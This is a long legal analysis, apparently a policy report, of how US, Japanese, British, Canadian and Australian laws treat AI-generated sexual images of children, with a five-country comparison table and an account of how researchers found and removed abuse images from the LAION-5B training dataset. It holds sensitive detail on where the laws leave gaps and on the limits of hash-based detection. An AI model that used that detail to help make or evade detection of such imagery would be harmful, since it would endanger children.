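In his separate opinion, Lee also raised an argument the government had not made. *Free Speech Coalition* concerned images produced "without using any real children", but AI models learn from existing pictures, and researchers have found abuse images in training data. Lee wrote that many of the concerns in *Osborne* would apply if people who want synthetic images create a demand for real abuse images to train models on. The court did not have enough evidence to decide the point.

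The argument is strongest for models that offenders have specially trained on abuse images. Someone who wants to improve such a model has a reason to collect more abuse images, and might pay for new ones. *Osborne* allows governments to attack that kind of market. If the training images show a particular victim, the model can also keep producing new pictures of that child long after the original abuse.

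The argument about demand is weaker for general-purpose models. The experiment by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues suggests that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and adult pornography. If so, it could produce synthetic CSAM without any abuse images in its training data, and more demand for the output would not necessarily mean more demand for abuse.

Training on ordinary photographs of children, such as school photographs, is different because it neither records abuse nor rewards anyone for committing it. The child still has an interest in how others use the picture, which is why the Supreme Court distinguished altered images in 2002. But an altered image affects a specific child, whereas a child whose photograph was among billions of training pictures is unlikely to be recognisable in the output. If the output does show an identifiable child, the law on altered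 images can already cover it.

The federal definition of child pornography includes sexual images whose production involved the use of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. If training counted as part of production, even a sexual image of two adults could arguably meet that definition if the model was trained on a few abuse images. Courts would probably avoid this by requiring a closer link between the source and the finished image, as British police did when they sorted the files in the Nelson case.

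That connection may be difficult to prove. Most users do not know which pictures a developer used, and in *Anderegg* the government could not link the images to any child. The premise that a synthetic image has no victim is doubtful for some specialised models, but training on ordinary photographs does little to undermine it. A law based on training would also cover different images from the present law. It could cover a cartoon from a model trained on abuse images, but not a photorealistic picture from a model trained without them.

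### State laws

States prosecute many of these cases under their own laws, which are subject to the same constitutional limits. *Stanley*, *Ferber* and *Osborne* all began as state prosecutions.

According to the Legislative Council, North Dakota's House Bill 1386 of 2025 extended the definition of a minor to include a computer-generated visual representation of one, and applied the offence of possession to such images. Possession is normally a Class C felony, but becomes a more serious Class B felony if, for example, there are 20 or more images or a child shown is under 12. Read literally, the new wording could cover an anime image made with AI but not a similar one drawn in pencil. Liability would then depend more on the tool than on the picture's appearance, the opposite of the British approach.

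The Council's summary of the possession offence does not mention an obscenity requirement. If the courts interpret the offence as having none, a conviction for possessing an image of an invented child would be hard to reconcile with *Free Speech Coalition*. North Dakota is in the Eighth Circuit, but *Buie* and *Seaton* would not support the law, because both rulings depended on the federal statute's obscenity requirement.

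Texas's Senate Bill 20, also from 2025, names cartoons and animation alongside AI-generated images, but is more cautious in that it covers only obscene material that appears to show a child. That limit should protect it against the main objection in *Free Speech Coalition*. But the law punishes possession as well as distribution, so a defendant who kept such images at home could rely on *Stanley*. The Seventh Circuit's decision would not bind a Texas court, though its reasoning might persuade one.

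Federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI are unlikely to remove these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop proposals for overriding state AI laws that conflict with a national framework, but the order exempted child safety laws. Companies that offer image generators nationwide will therefore still have to deal with state definitions that differ from one another and from the federal one.

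## Japan: real children are protected, anime-style drawings are left out

Japan's law on child pornography covers only pictures of real children. It does not apply to an anime-style drawing or a photorealistic AI-generated image of an invented child. It can apply to a computer-made picture that depicts a real child closely enough. Courts have convicted a designer who traced old photographs and, in June 2026, a former teacher who possessed AI-altered pictures of two girls. Drawings of invented children can still fall under Japan's general obscenity law, which punishes distributing obscene material but not merely owning it.

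### The 1999 Act and the ban on possession

Japan's 1999 Act on child prostitution and child pornography made it a crime to produce or distribute child pornography, but not to possess it. Parliament added a possession offence in June 2014. According to the Taipei Times, Japan was then the only G7 country where possession was legal. The new penalty did not apply for the first year.

Japan's *Act on Regulation and Punishment of Acts Relating to Child Prostitution* (1999), in the official English version from Japanese Law Translation, defines a child as "a person under 18 years of age". Child pornography is a photograph, computer file or other medium that depicts a child in sexual intercourse or similar conduct, in sexual touching, or naked or partly naked. The 2014 amendment narrowed the nudity category to pictures that expose or emphasise sexual parts of the body and are also sexually arousing.

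| Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Possessing the material to satisfy sexual interest | One year, or a fine of ¥1 million |
| Providing it to someone, or making or possessing it for that purpose | Three years, or a fine of ¥3 million |
| Making it by having a child pose or by filming a child secretly | Three years, or a fine of ¥3 million |
| Providing it to many or unspecified people or displaying it publicly, or making or possessing it for that purpose | Five years, a fine of ¥5 million, or both |

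Japan's possession offence is narrower than its British and Canadian equivalents. Prosecutors must show that the accused acquired the material voluntarily and kept it for sexual interest, so a developer who discovers illegal photographs in a training dataset probably does not commit the offence. Another article prohibits possession "without valid reason" but sets no penalty. The developer would find it hard to show a valid reason for leaving the photographs in the dataset.

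The Act does not punish every way of making an image either. If someone uses AI to alter a classmate's photograph and keeps the result private, none of the production offences seems to apply, because the person did not make the child pose, film her secretly or intend to share the picture. The remaining offence is possession, which carries a maximum of one year in prison, far less than Canada's maximum for making such an image.

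A court can also fine a company if an employee commits one of the production or distribution offences in the course of its business. The Act otherwise requires internet companies only to "endeavor" to cooperate with investigators and prevent the material from spreading.

### Why drawings are outside the Act

The Act does not mention manga, anime or computer graphics, although news reports in 2014 said the amended law excluded them. They are excluded because the child must be real, a requirement the Act does not state explicitly either. Unlike the Canadian and Australian courts, Japan's Supreme Court held in 2020 that child pornography does not include pictures of a child who is not real.

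In 2014, legislators chose to leave drawings out after appeals to protect freedom of expression, the Taipei Times reported. Article 3 of the Act similarly requires the authorities not to infringe on academic research, artistic activity or the press, and not to use the Act for purposes other than protecting children.

In 2021, the Japanese Communist Party revived the dispute by calling for tighter restrictions, and both sides made much the same arguments as before. In VICE's *Why Japan Can’t Bring Itself to Ban Sexual Depictions of Children*, the media scholar Shinichiro Harata explained that creators feared a broad ban would spread to less objectionable comics. Manga for adults is an established part of Japanese publishing, and a rule based on how old a character looks could affect much of it. Creators also pointed to the lack of conclusive evidence that manga with sexual depictions of children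 leads to abuse. The governing Liberal Democratic Party welcomed further debate but officially supported the 2014 position.

In the case that led to the 2020 ruling, the defence argued that the Act exists only to protect the rights of individual children. An invented character has no such rights, so on this view a ban on drawings would need a different justification and probably a different law.

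Campaigners for a ban reply that sexual manga harms real children indirectly. Kazuna Kanajiri, who chairs a Japanese group opposed to pornography and sexual violence, told VICE that offenders use fictional material in grooming and that its easy availability has made it seem normal. Other critics worry that children who grow up surrounded by it will come to think that adults may treat them as sexual objects. In 2015, the UN's special envoy on child protection urged Japan to ban such manga, and treaty bodies, payment networks and others abroad have continued to press Japan since.

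Some of the evidence in this debate is poor. The case of Tsutomu Miyazaki, which critics often cite, is very weak evidence about the millions of people who read manga. He murdered four young girls and owned thousands of videos, which included anime but also recordings of child abuse. Police figures showing a tenfold rise in child pornography cases between 2000 and 2014 cover the production and circulation of abuse images, so they are not evidence for either side about drawings. The argument that such drawings can be used to groom children is more plausible, but it better supports punishing people who show them to children than people who keep them at home.

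The Communist Party eventually clarified that it did not want a blanket ban. The public may be less protective of drawings than the parties are. In an early 2025 survey of 1,200 people by the charity ChildFund Japan, about 70% thought the law should regulate sexual images of children whether or not the children exist (Murakami, 2025, *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers*). The question included fake images, so some respondents may have been thinking of deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of actual people) rather than comics.

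### Obscenity law and the Tokyo ordinance

Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly display obscene material, or to possess it for sale. The law covers drawings as well as photographs. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine of ¥2.5 million, or both. *Regulating Lolicon*, a law journal article named after a Japanese genre of sexualised drawings of young girls, discusses a case in which the Supreme Court ruled an adult manga publication obscene.

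Article 175 traditionally covers material that needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. The age of the people or characters shown is not a separate test. The child pornography law is broader in one respect, because a picture of a real child does not have to be excessively arousing. Artistic value can count in a defendant's favour under Article 175. In *2017 (A) 829*, a case about distributing obscene computer data, the Supreme Court of Japan considered how courts should examine whether artistic or ideological qualities reduce the sexual effect.

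To lower the risk of prosecution, Japanese publishers and video producers usually cover genitals with blurring, bars or a mosaic of large pixels. The Penal Code does not require this, and a censored work can still be obscene, but the custom allows a large trade in explicit comics. The custom only concerns which body parts a picture shows, so the trade includes works whose characters look like children. A foreign court that judged the same drawing by the character's apparent age might find the mosaic irrelevant.

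An image generator follows this custom only if its developer makes it do so. A company that sends uncensored explicit pictures to customers in Japan therefore risks prosecution under Article 175, even if every character is plainly adult. Its lawyers could argue that distribution means supplying material to many or unspecified people, whereas the service makes a different picture for each customer. That argument would be weaker if anyone could sign up and the service routinely produced obscene images.

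Tokyo also restricts what shops may sell to young people. The metropolitan assembly amended its youth ordinance in December 2010, after rejecting an earlier draft that focused on characters who appeared to be under 18. The amendment covers manga and anime that glorify or exaggerate sex between close relatives or sexual acts that would be crimes in real life. Shops must keep titles the city designates away from customers under 18, but adults may still buy them. The ordinance does not make any drawing illegal to create or own.

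### The designer who traced photographs

In the leading case on computer images, a graphic designer from Gifu used image-editing software to make nude pictures of girls from photographs in old books. He sold them online to three people in 2012 and 2013 for a total of ¥4,410. In March 2016 the Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence and fined him ¥300,000. The Japan Times (2016) described the verdict as the first of its kind on computer graphics.

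The charges covered 34 images, but the courts found that only three were child pornography. For each image, the prosecution had to prove that the person in the source photograph existed, that she was under 18 in it, and that the computer graphic still depicted her. The Tokyo High Court (2017) largely accepted the trial judges' reasoning and explained why the other 31 images did not qualify.

| Result | Images |
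|---|---|
| The doctor who estimated ages for the prosecution had not assessed the matching photograph | 7 |
| Nobody could find the original book, so the person's existence was not certain | 6 |
| The evidence did not prove that the person was under 18 | 17 |
| The graphic differed too much from the photograph | 1 |
| Child pornography | 3 |

The court ruled out more images because of weak age evidence than for any other reason. The doctor had estimated the girls' ages from signs of physical development, a method the judges considered too uncertain except in the clearest cases. Under British, Canadian or Australian law, the court could instead have asked how old the girls looked.

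The judges decided whether a graphic depicted the girl in the photograph by asking whether an ordinary person would recognise the two as the same. The poses did not have to match exactly. The High Court also saw no reason to treat hand-drawn pictures differently from mechanical copies, because someone can heavily edit a photograph or draw a person faithfully. It noted that legislators had assumed from the start that the Act could cover paintings.

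The Act may therefore apply to a drawing of a real child, even though people commonly say it exempts manga. In practice, this depends on how closely the drawing resembles the child. One of the 34 images did not qualify partly because the body's outlines did not match the photograph, and most anime-style pictures would depart much further from their source. British law is stricter about cartoons made from photographs, because the rule used in the Nelson case depends on a picture's source and not on resemblance.

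The designer also claimed he was creating art. The High Court agreed that artistic, academic or ideological qualities could reduce a picture's sexual effect enough to take it outside the Act. It did not believe they had done so here, partly because the designer had told investigators he wanted to recreate photographs the Act had banned.

The High Court replaced the suspended prison sentence with only a fine of ¥300,000. The photographs dated from 1982 to 1984, and the women in them had long been adults. The judges found that the designer had not concretely violated any child's rights, but that he had done wrong by encouraging a social climate that treats children as sexual objects, which could lead to future abuse.

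This reasoning could also apply to invented children, whom the law excludes. If the Act is partly meant to prevent such a climate, a realistic drawing of a girl who never existed might contribute to it just as much. The High Court avoided that conclusion by requiring the child to be real, whatever other interests the Act protects.

The designer appealed again, arguing that the person depicted must still be under 18 when the picture is made. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2020. It held in *2017 (A) 242* that the picture must depict a real child, but that the child may have grown up by the time it is made. Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi added an explanation based on the individual instead of the social climate. He reasoned that a child's interest in not becoming the target of sexual exploitation still deserves protection after she turns 18.

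Yamaguchi's explanation fits altered images well, because a person has an obvious grievance at any age if someone turns their childhood photograph into pornography. The explanation provides no basis for extending the Act to invented children. The High Court's concern about social attitudes would give more support for that extension.

### The Nagoya ruling on AI images

The designer had started from nude photographs. An AI image editor can invent the body from an ordinary picture of a clothed child, so it was less clear that the result depicted a real child, as the Act required. Murakami reported in September 2025 that prosecutors found deepfakes difficult to prosecute for this reason, and that police were using other laws instead. In one case, police referred a schoolboy to prosecutors for defamation after he made a fake nude image of a classmate.

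On 4 June 2026 the Nagoya District Court applied the Act's possession offence to such images for the first time. The defendant, Shota Suito, was a 35-year-old former primary school teacher who belonged to a group of seven teachers accused of sharing secretly filmed images of girls. He had sent another member photographs of two girls taking part in school activities, and that member used an AI editing website to make nude images of the girls.

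Jiji Press's *AI生成画像も「児童ポルノ」と認定* (2026) reports that Judge Takaaki Matsumoto connected the images to the girls by tracing them to the school photographs and the website that had altered them, and by finding that the faces and poses matched the originals. He also found the images realistic enough for a viewer to take them for real nude photographs of the girls.

The questions from the designer's case are quite easy to answer here with the same evidence. The girls were pupils, so nobody had to estimate their ages from a picture, and the original photographs showed that they existed. The important step was accepting that an image can depict a real child even though the naked body in it is not hers. This is sensible, because the girl others recognise is the one the image harms.

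It is less clear how much the decision depended on the finding about realism. If an image must pass for a photograph, a cartoon made from a child's school picture would fall outside the Act. The High Court suggested otherwise in 2017, when it said that the method of depiction does not matter as long as an ordinary person would recognise the child. Matsumoto did not have to choose between these positions because the images before him were both recognisable and realistic.

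The ruling also has limited authority because a district court's decision does not bind other courts. Suito admitted all the charges, according to Japan Today's *Ex-Nagoya teacher gets 3.5 years for sharing voyeuristic student images*, so nobody argued against the wider reading. His sentence of three years and six months also covered secret filming, sharing the recordings and damaging pupils' property. It could not have been for the AI images alone, because possession carries at most one year.

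Police and prosecutors have since taken the same approach. In August 2026 Tokyo Weekender reported the arrest of a man accused of making about 300 nude images of female athletes, some as young as 12. It also reported that the Ministry of Justice accepts that AI-generated images of real children can be child pornography. One victim was in her forties, but her image was made from a photograph taken in her first year of middle school. Prosecutors were pursuing defamation in her case. The 2020 ruling might have supported a child pornography charge for her too, since it does not matter that the person has grown up, but prosecutors would have had to persuade a court that the altered image still showed her as a child.

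### Realistic images of nobody in particular

The Act does not cover making, keeping or distributing a photorealistic synthetic image that shows no identifiable child, however young the person looks. Article 175 may apply to distribution, but there is a fair chance it would not if the image were censored in the usual way. In the United Kingdom, the same image would be illegal as a pseudo-photograph.

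The gap can also affect cases with real victims. The prosecution has to prove that the child exists, and in the designer's case it failed to do so for six images because nobody could find the books they came from. For the others, the judges inferred that the photographs showed real people partly because the books dated from about 1981 to 1999, when it was difficult to alter photographs heavily. Judges could not reason this way about a file made in 2026. A defendant with photographs of an unidentified child could say that a computer had generated them, and police would need technical evidence or a confession to disprove it. Japan has no equivalent of the U.S. rule that requires the defendant to prove such a claim.

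Training an image generator on photographs of real children does little to bring its output under Japan's law. Under the High Court's test, an output would depict a child from the training pictures only if an ordinary viewer could recognise that child in it. In April 2025 The Japan Times reported that people whose photographs developers had used to train such generators had no clear way to seek justice.

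The model file is probably outside the Act, because the definition requires an image "recognizable by the sense of sight" and the file contains only numbers. Australia's law refers to data from which an image can be generated, which leaves more room to argue that a model file is covered.

### Local rules and national proposals

Most Japanese reform proposals respond to fakes of real children, especially those that pupils make of one another. Police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, more than the 114 in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). In 83 of the cases, the suspects attended the same school as the victim. Greater awareness may explain part of the increase, because the figures include only cases that reached the police.

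Tottori, a prefecture in western Japan, acted before the national government. Murakami reports that it revised an ordinance in August 2025 to ban and penalize making sexual fakes from photographs of children. Tokyo Weekender dates the fines to July 2026 and says they apply to residents who create or distribute such images. The ordinance fills part of the gap in the national Act by punishing creation, but it covers only images made from photographs of real children.

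The national government has preferred to use existing laws. In May 2025, while Parliament was considering an AI bill, a member asked whether the bill would help prevent AI-generated child pornography. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that where existing laws were inadequate and people's rights were at risk, the government could investigate and then give guidance or advice. 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a Japanese summary of the exchange, notes that he set no criteria for when an investigation should lead to new legislation.

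The bill became law that month, and in January 2026 the government used it to begin a review of sexual deepfakes. The Japan News' *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue* (2026) defines these as fake obscene images of real individuals, so the review does not appear to extend to invented children. Answering the government's inquiries under the AI law was voluntary, and some companies did not cooperate.

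A government panel proposed stronger powers over AI companies on 27 November 2026. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government would first recommend a correction and then issue an order. A company would face a penalty only if it ignored the order or a demand for information. The specific duties concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats. They would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm, so they would not cover many small image generators. The government plans to submit a bill in 2027.

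The Children and Families Agency is preparing separate legislation for the same parliamentary session. In July 2026 its advisory panel suggested that social media operators assess the risks their services create for children, and the government is considering penalties for those with inadequate safeguards, according to The Nation's *Japan weighs penalties for platforms over child online safety* (2026). Such a duty could make it harder to circulate deepfakes among pupils. The proposals concern children who use online services and would not change the definition of child pornography.

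## The same images judged under all five laws

The table below applies the five laws to the same five images. Each is a sexually explicit picture with no artistic, scientific or educational purpose, made by an adult using an AI system. "Making" and "keeping" mean doing so privately, and "sharing" means posting the picture online.

"Yes" means the act is an offence under the country's law on images of children. "If obscene" and "if offensive" mean prosecutors must also prove that the picture is obscene or offensive. "Obscenity law only" means the law on images of children does not cover the act, but a general ban on distributing obscene material might. "Unsettled" means neither the statute nor a court ruling gives a clear answer. The American column gives federal law, and the Australian column assumes the picture came through the internet, as most of the federal offences there require.

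| Image | Act | England and Wales | Canada | Australia | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image of a real child | Making | Yes | Unsettled | Yes | If obscene | No |
| | Sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Keeping | Yes | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic synthetic image | Making | Yes | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| | Sharing | Yes | Yes | If offensive | If obscene | Obscenity law only |
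| | Keeping | Yes | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| Anime-style character who looks under 18 | Making | No | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| | Sharing | Obscenity law only | Yes | If offensive | If obscene | Obscenity law only |
| | Keeping | If obscene | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| The same character with a stated adult age | Making | No | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
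| | Sharing | Obscenity law only | Unsettled | If offensive | If obscene | Obscenity law only |
| | Keeping | If obscene | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| Drawing based on a photograph of a real child | Making | Yes | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | No |
| | Sharing | Yes | Yes | If offensive | If obscene | If recognisable |
| | Keeping | Yes | Unsettled | If offensive | Unsettled | If recognisable |

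A "no" for making often doesn't mean that someone can legally make a picture and keep it, because saving the picture counts as possessing it. In Japan, possessing altered images is an offence.

### What causes each difference

An altered image of a real child and a photorealistic synthetic image can look exactly alike. Because the child in the synthetic image does not exist, Japan's child pornography law does not cover it, and prosecutors in the United States generally have to prove that it is obscene. The other three countries treat the two images much the same.

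A review of British law by Childlight (2025) calls the law "silent" on whether England's offences for pseudo-photographs extend to fictitious children, and recommends an amendment. But section 7(8) of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys that impression. This seems to cover fictitious children, since an image of an invented child can convey that impression as well as an image of a real one.

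Realism matters most in Britain. If the invented child is an anime character instead of a lifelike figure, English prosecutors must use section 62, which covers only possession and requires the image to be obscene. Childlight notes that in Scotland neither making nor possessing such a drawing is an offence. The same drawing could therefore be legal to possess in Edinburgh but illegal in Newcastle. Realism makes little difference in Canada and Australia, whose laws cover both kinds of image, or in Japan, whose law excludes both.

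Stating that the character is an adult has limited legal effect. English and Australian law go by how old she looks, while in Japan her age is irrelevant because she is not a real person. Canadian law is unsettled because the Supreme Court has not said how much weight to give a caption that contradicts the image. An American defendant could argue that the picture does not show a minor, but that would be of limited help to someone who had shared it, because distributing obscene material is illegal whatever the age of the people in it.

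For drawings of real children, English law considers whether the picture was made from a photograph, while Japanese law considers how closely it resembles the child. A cartoon made from a school photograph but no longer resembling the pupil could count as a photograph in England and fall outside the Japanese law. A close likeness drawn from memory could fall under the Japanese law but not count as a photograph in England. In the United States, a drawing of an identifiable child might count as an altered image, in which case prosecutors would not need to prove obscenity.

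The remaining differences come from Canada's personal-use exception and the American right to keep obscene material at home.

### What all five forbid, and what at least one forbids

Sharing an altered image of a real child is the only act in the table that is illegal under all five laws. Photographs of real abuse, which the table leaves out, are also illegal under all five. Keeping an altered image is illegal under four, and the only doubt is whether Canada's personal-use exception could cover a picture made partly from someone's photograph. The Japanese answers for AI-altered images are less certain than they look, because they rest largely on one district court ruling.

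More images are illegal in all five countries if general obscenity laws count. Someone who publishes an explicit, uncensored picture of an invented child risks prosecution in each of them, though in Japan the charge would not depend on the character's age. Covering the genitals in the usual Japanese way might avoid prosecution in Japan, but probably would not in Canada.

Police already use a narrower common standard, INTERPOL's "Baseline" list of digital fingerprints, which is meant to cover only material that would be illegal in any country. *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024), a survey for INHOPE, the international network of CSAM reporting hotlines, describes the criteria. The child must be real and look younger than about 12 or 13, and the file must show sexual activity or focus on the child's sexual or anal area. Artificially created images do not qualify. The list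 is useful for finding the worst known files, but a company that blocked only files on the list would miss most of what these five countries prohibit.

Every image and act in the table is forbidden by at least one of the five laws. Australian law alone covers all 15 rows if a court finds the pictures offensive. But a company could not comply with all five by following Australian law alone, because England and Japan also restrict some images of adults. England bans some realistic pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16, and Japan's obscenity law can apply to uncensored pictures of people who are plainly adults.

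### How the five compare with other countries

The widest survey of national laws, the ICMEC review, cannot show how many countries ban images of children who do not exist, because none of its five criteria covers whether the child must be real. The criteria are whether a country has a specific law on child sexual abuse material, defines the material, covers offences that use technology, bans possession and requires internet providers to report what they find. The 10th edition, from November 2023, found that 138 of 196 countries met at least four of the criteria, up from 27 in 2006, and that ten had no specific law.

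Kuo and Raidma's survey covers fewer countries but does ask about several kinds of image. It counts 61 countries, 47 of them in Europe.

| Kind of image | Illegal | Depends on context | Not illegal | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, manga and other artistic depictions | 44 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Digitally generated images | 40 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Realistic images of a minor | 55 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
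| Adults who appear to be minors | 27 | 2 | 23 | 9 |

The figures for drawings and digitally generated images are closer than they look. Of the countries with an answer, 73% ban drawings, 78% ban digitally generated images, and 93% ban realistic images. Several countries in the first and third columns also attach conditions. The survey relies partly on reports from national hotlines, its US information dates from 2020, and it leaves out Canada. The sample includes so many European countries that the percentages are a poor guide to the whole world.

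Japan is one of ten countries in the survey where drawings are not illegal, along with Denmark, Finland and Hungary. The survey lists realistic images as not illegal in only three countries besides Japan, namely Bosnia and Herzegovina, Slovakia and, with qualifications, the United States. On this evidence, Japan's position on photorealistic images is more unusual than its position on drawings, although foreign criticism has concentrated on manga.

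Other countries have different rules. According to Kuo and Raidma, the Netherlands bans a drawing only if it realistically represents a child. Sweden punishes people who distribute highly realistic drawings but not those who draw and keep them for personal use, which resembles the Canadian exception. Italy generally allows drawings but can punish one based on a photograph of actual abuse.

Some of the counts are already out of date, and the trend is towards wider bans. Contrario ICL's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to criminalise using AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes. Ward's *UNICEF calls for criminalization of AI content depicting child sex abuse* (2026) reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, called on every country in February 2026 to criminalise the creation of AI-generated CSAM.

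### Why a company cannot rely on its home law

Suppose a company incorporated in Japan runs an image generator on servers in the United States and employs moderators in Australia. A customer in England asks for a photorealistic image of a child, and the generator produces it.

The customer has almost certainly made an indecent pseudo-photograph. The Crown Prosecution Service says English courts can try someone who downloads an image in England from a foreign host, so the location of the servers is no defence. The company may have distributed obscene material from its American servers, if prosecutors can prove that it acted knowingly. A moderator in Sydney who opens the file has used the internet to access child abuse material, and may need to show that the work fits one of the Code's narrow defences. If the company followed only the law of its home country, it would consult only Japan's child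 pornography law, which does not apply to the picture.

Some laws also reach across borders, including Australia's online safety rules and, once it is in force, the British offence covering image generators. A traveller's file that was legal to keep in Tokyo may be illegal to possess at Heathrow. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for border officers to make anyone they reasonably suspect of carrying digital CSAM unlock their devices.

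Even when an image is plainly illegal, countries may differ on whether the company is guilty as well as the user. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) says this question has no simple answer, and examines it under German law because the result depends on the jurisdiction. According to a criminal law chapter from Oxford University Press, making an obscene article is not itself an offence in England, but people who help to make it may be liable for its publication. A prosecutor could try to apply that principle to a company whose generator drew an obscene cartoon that a customer then published, although the company would probably have to know a good deal about what the customer was doing.

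### Three ways to respond

A company could follow the strictest law everywhere. It would then not need to know where its users are, and it could treat every "unsettled" answer in the table as a "yes". But it would refuse some pictures that are legal for the person asking, including drawings of adult characters with youthful faces. It is free to refuse them even in the United States, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses. The company would still have to decide how far to take this approach, because the strictest rule, applied literally, would require a Japanese-style mosaic on explicit pictures of adults in all five countries, which few customers outside Japan would expect.

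Varying the rule by location preserves more lawful uses. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, did this in January 2026 when it blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. Ward notes that xAI did not name the countries, so outsiders could not compare its list with the law.

Many of the legal uncertainties in the table would matter less to such a company. Of the 19 unsettled answers, all Canadian or American, 18 concern making or keeping images privately. The company sends its pictures to customers, so its position is closer to that of someone sharing an image, and the only unsettled answer on sharing is Canada's on stated age.

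The practical difficulties are more serious. The company will sometimes misjudge a user's location, and it cannot stop customers from taking files to a stricter country or sending them there. It also has to run a model that gives some customers images that would be criminal for others. Its staff may train, test or moderate that model from one of the stricter countries.

Following only the law of its home country is the cheapest option for a company, but it suits only a company whose users, staff and servers are all in that country. A Japanese company that applied Japanese law to its foreign customers could supply British customers with pictures that are illegal for them to make or possess.

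A developer that publishes its model's weights has to choose one rule for all countries before release, because the same file works in every country.

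## Removing illegal images from training data: the LAION-5B case

Training data is the first place where a developer can apply a single rule for every country. Most public evidence about illegal images in such data comes from LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION released for research and that anyone could inspect. Developers trained several popular image generators on parts of it.

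### How researchers searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption and a score estimating how likely the image was to be explicit. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so developers who wanted to train a model had to download them from the original websites and ended up with any illegal files among them.

In September 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, began checking the list after an outsider reported suspicious entries. Its chief technologist published the results that December: Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates. American researchers may not go looking for such images, so the team needed a method that never required anyone at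 Stanford to see one. Thiel described it to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team sent a sample of links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes its fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at the images and rule out mistakes.
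3. It used the confirmed matches to select related entries in the dataset and put those through PhotoDNA too.
4. It ran a classifier from Thorn on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. It compared fingerprints already stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of CSAM.

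The search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 could still include abuse images, because the Canadian reviewers could not always judge a person's age and an image might disappear from the web before anyone could check it. About 30% of all the links the team tested were already dead. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found.

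Even so, the validated images accounted for only about one in 5.8 million links. The study concluded that developers who had downloaded the full dataset probably possessed thousands of illegal images, which still left them with a legal problem. Thiel told Hendrix that the law was unclear about such cases because legislators had not considered someone with a thousand illegal files among almost six billion.

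### What the cleaned version removed

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the study. It complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a version of the dataset without 2,236 links to suspected CSAM.

LAION identified the entries to remove without opening any suspect links. It already had fingerprints of the dataset's images from an earlier project to prevent tampering. The Canadian centre and the IWF, the British hotline, supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of suspected abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with its own fingerprints and deleted the matching entries.

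The two large lists produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089, almost half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. This is probably because LAION was comparing exact fingerprints, which change when somebody resizes or re-saves a picture. PhotoDNA can recognise an altered copy, and Thiel's team had recorded the fingerprints of the versions in the dataset. A developer who relied only on exact matching against the large lists would have left many of those files in place.

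LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of links. It is an upper bound only for images that the partner organisations had catalogued by July 2024, some of which were probably no longer online. Thiel's guess also included images that nobody had catalogued.

The cleaned dataset also leaves out much other material. One version removes about 65 million entries that had a high explicitness score and suspicious words in their captions. A second removes about 176 million, including most pornography. These larger deletions resolved Thiel's concern that if LAION deleted only the illegal links, anyone could find them by comparing the old and new lists.

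Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted companies to withdraw the "tainted models". One company took down an older, lightly filtered model that same week, but it could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

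### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the more than 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by The Star, reports that Amazon had scanned training data from outside sources, including the public web, and removed the suspected material before training.

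The 1.1 million figure comes from Amazon's search for known photographs of real victims, not AI-generated images, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out. It includes what Amazon called "a high percentage of false positives", because the company deliberately set its software to accept loose matches. Without knowing that percentage, nobody outside Amazon can estimate how much CSAM was in the data.

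NCMEC could not use the reports because they did not include where the files came from. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024. The missing information could have helped police find victims and offenders, and helped other developers decide which websites to avoid.

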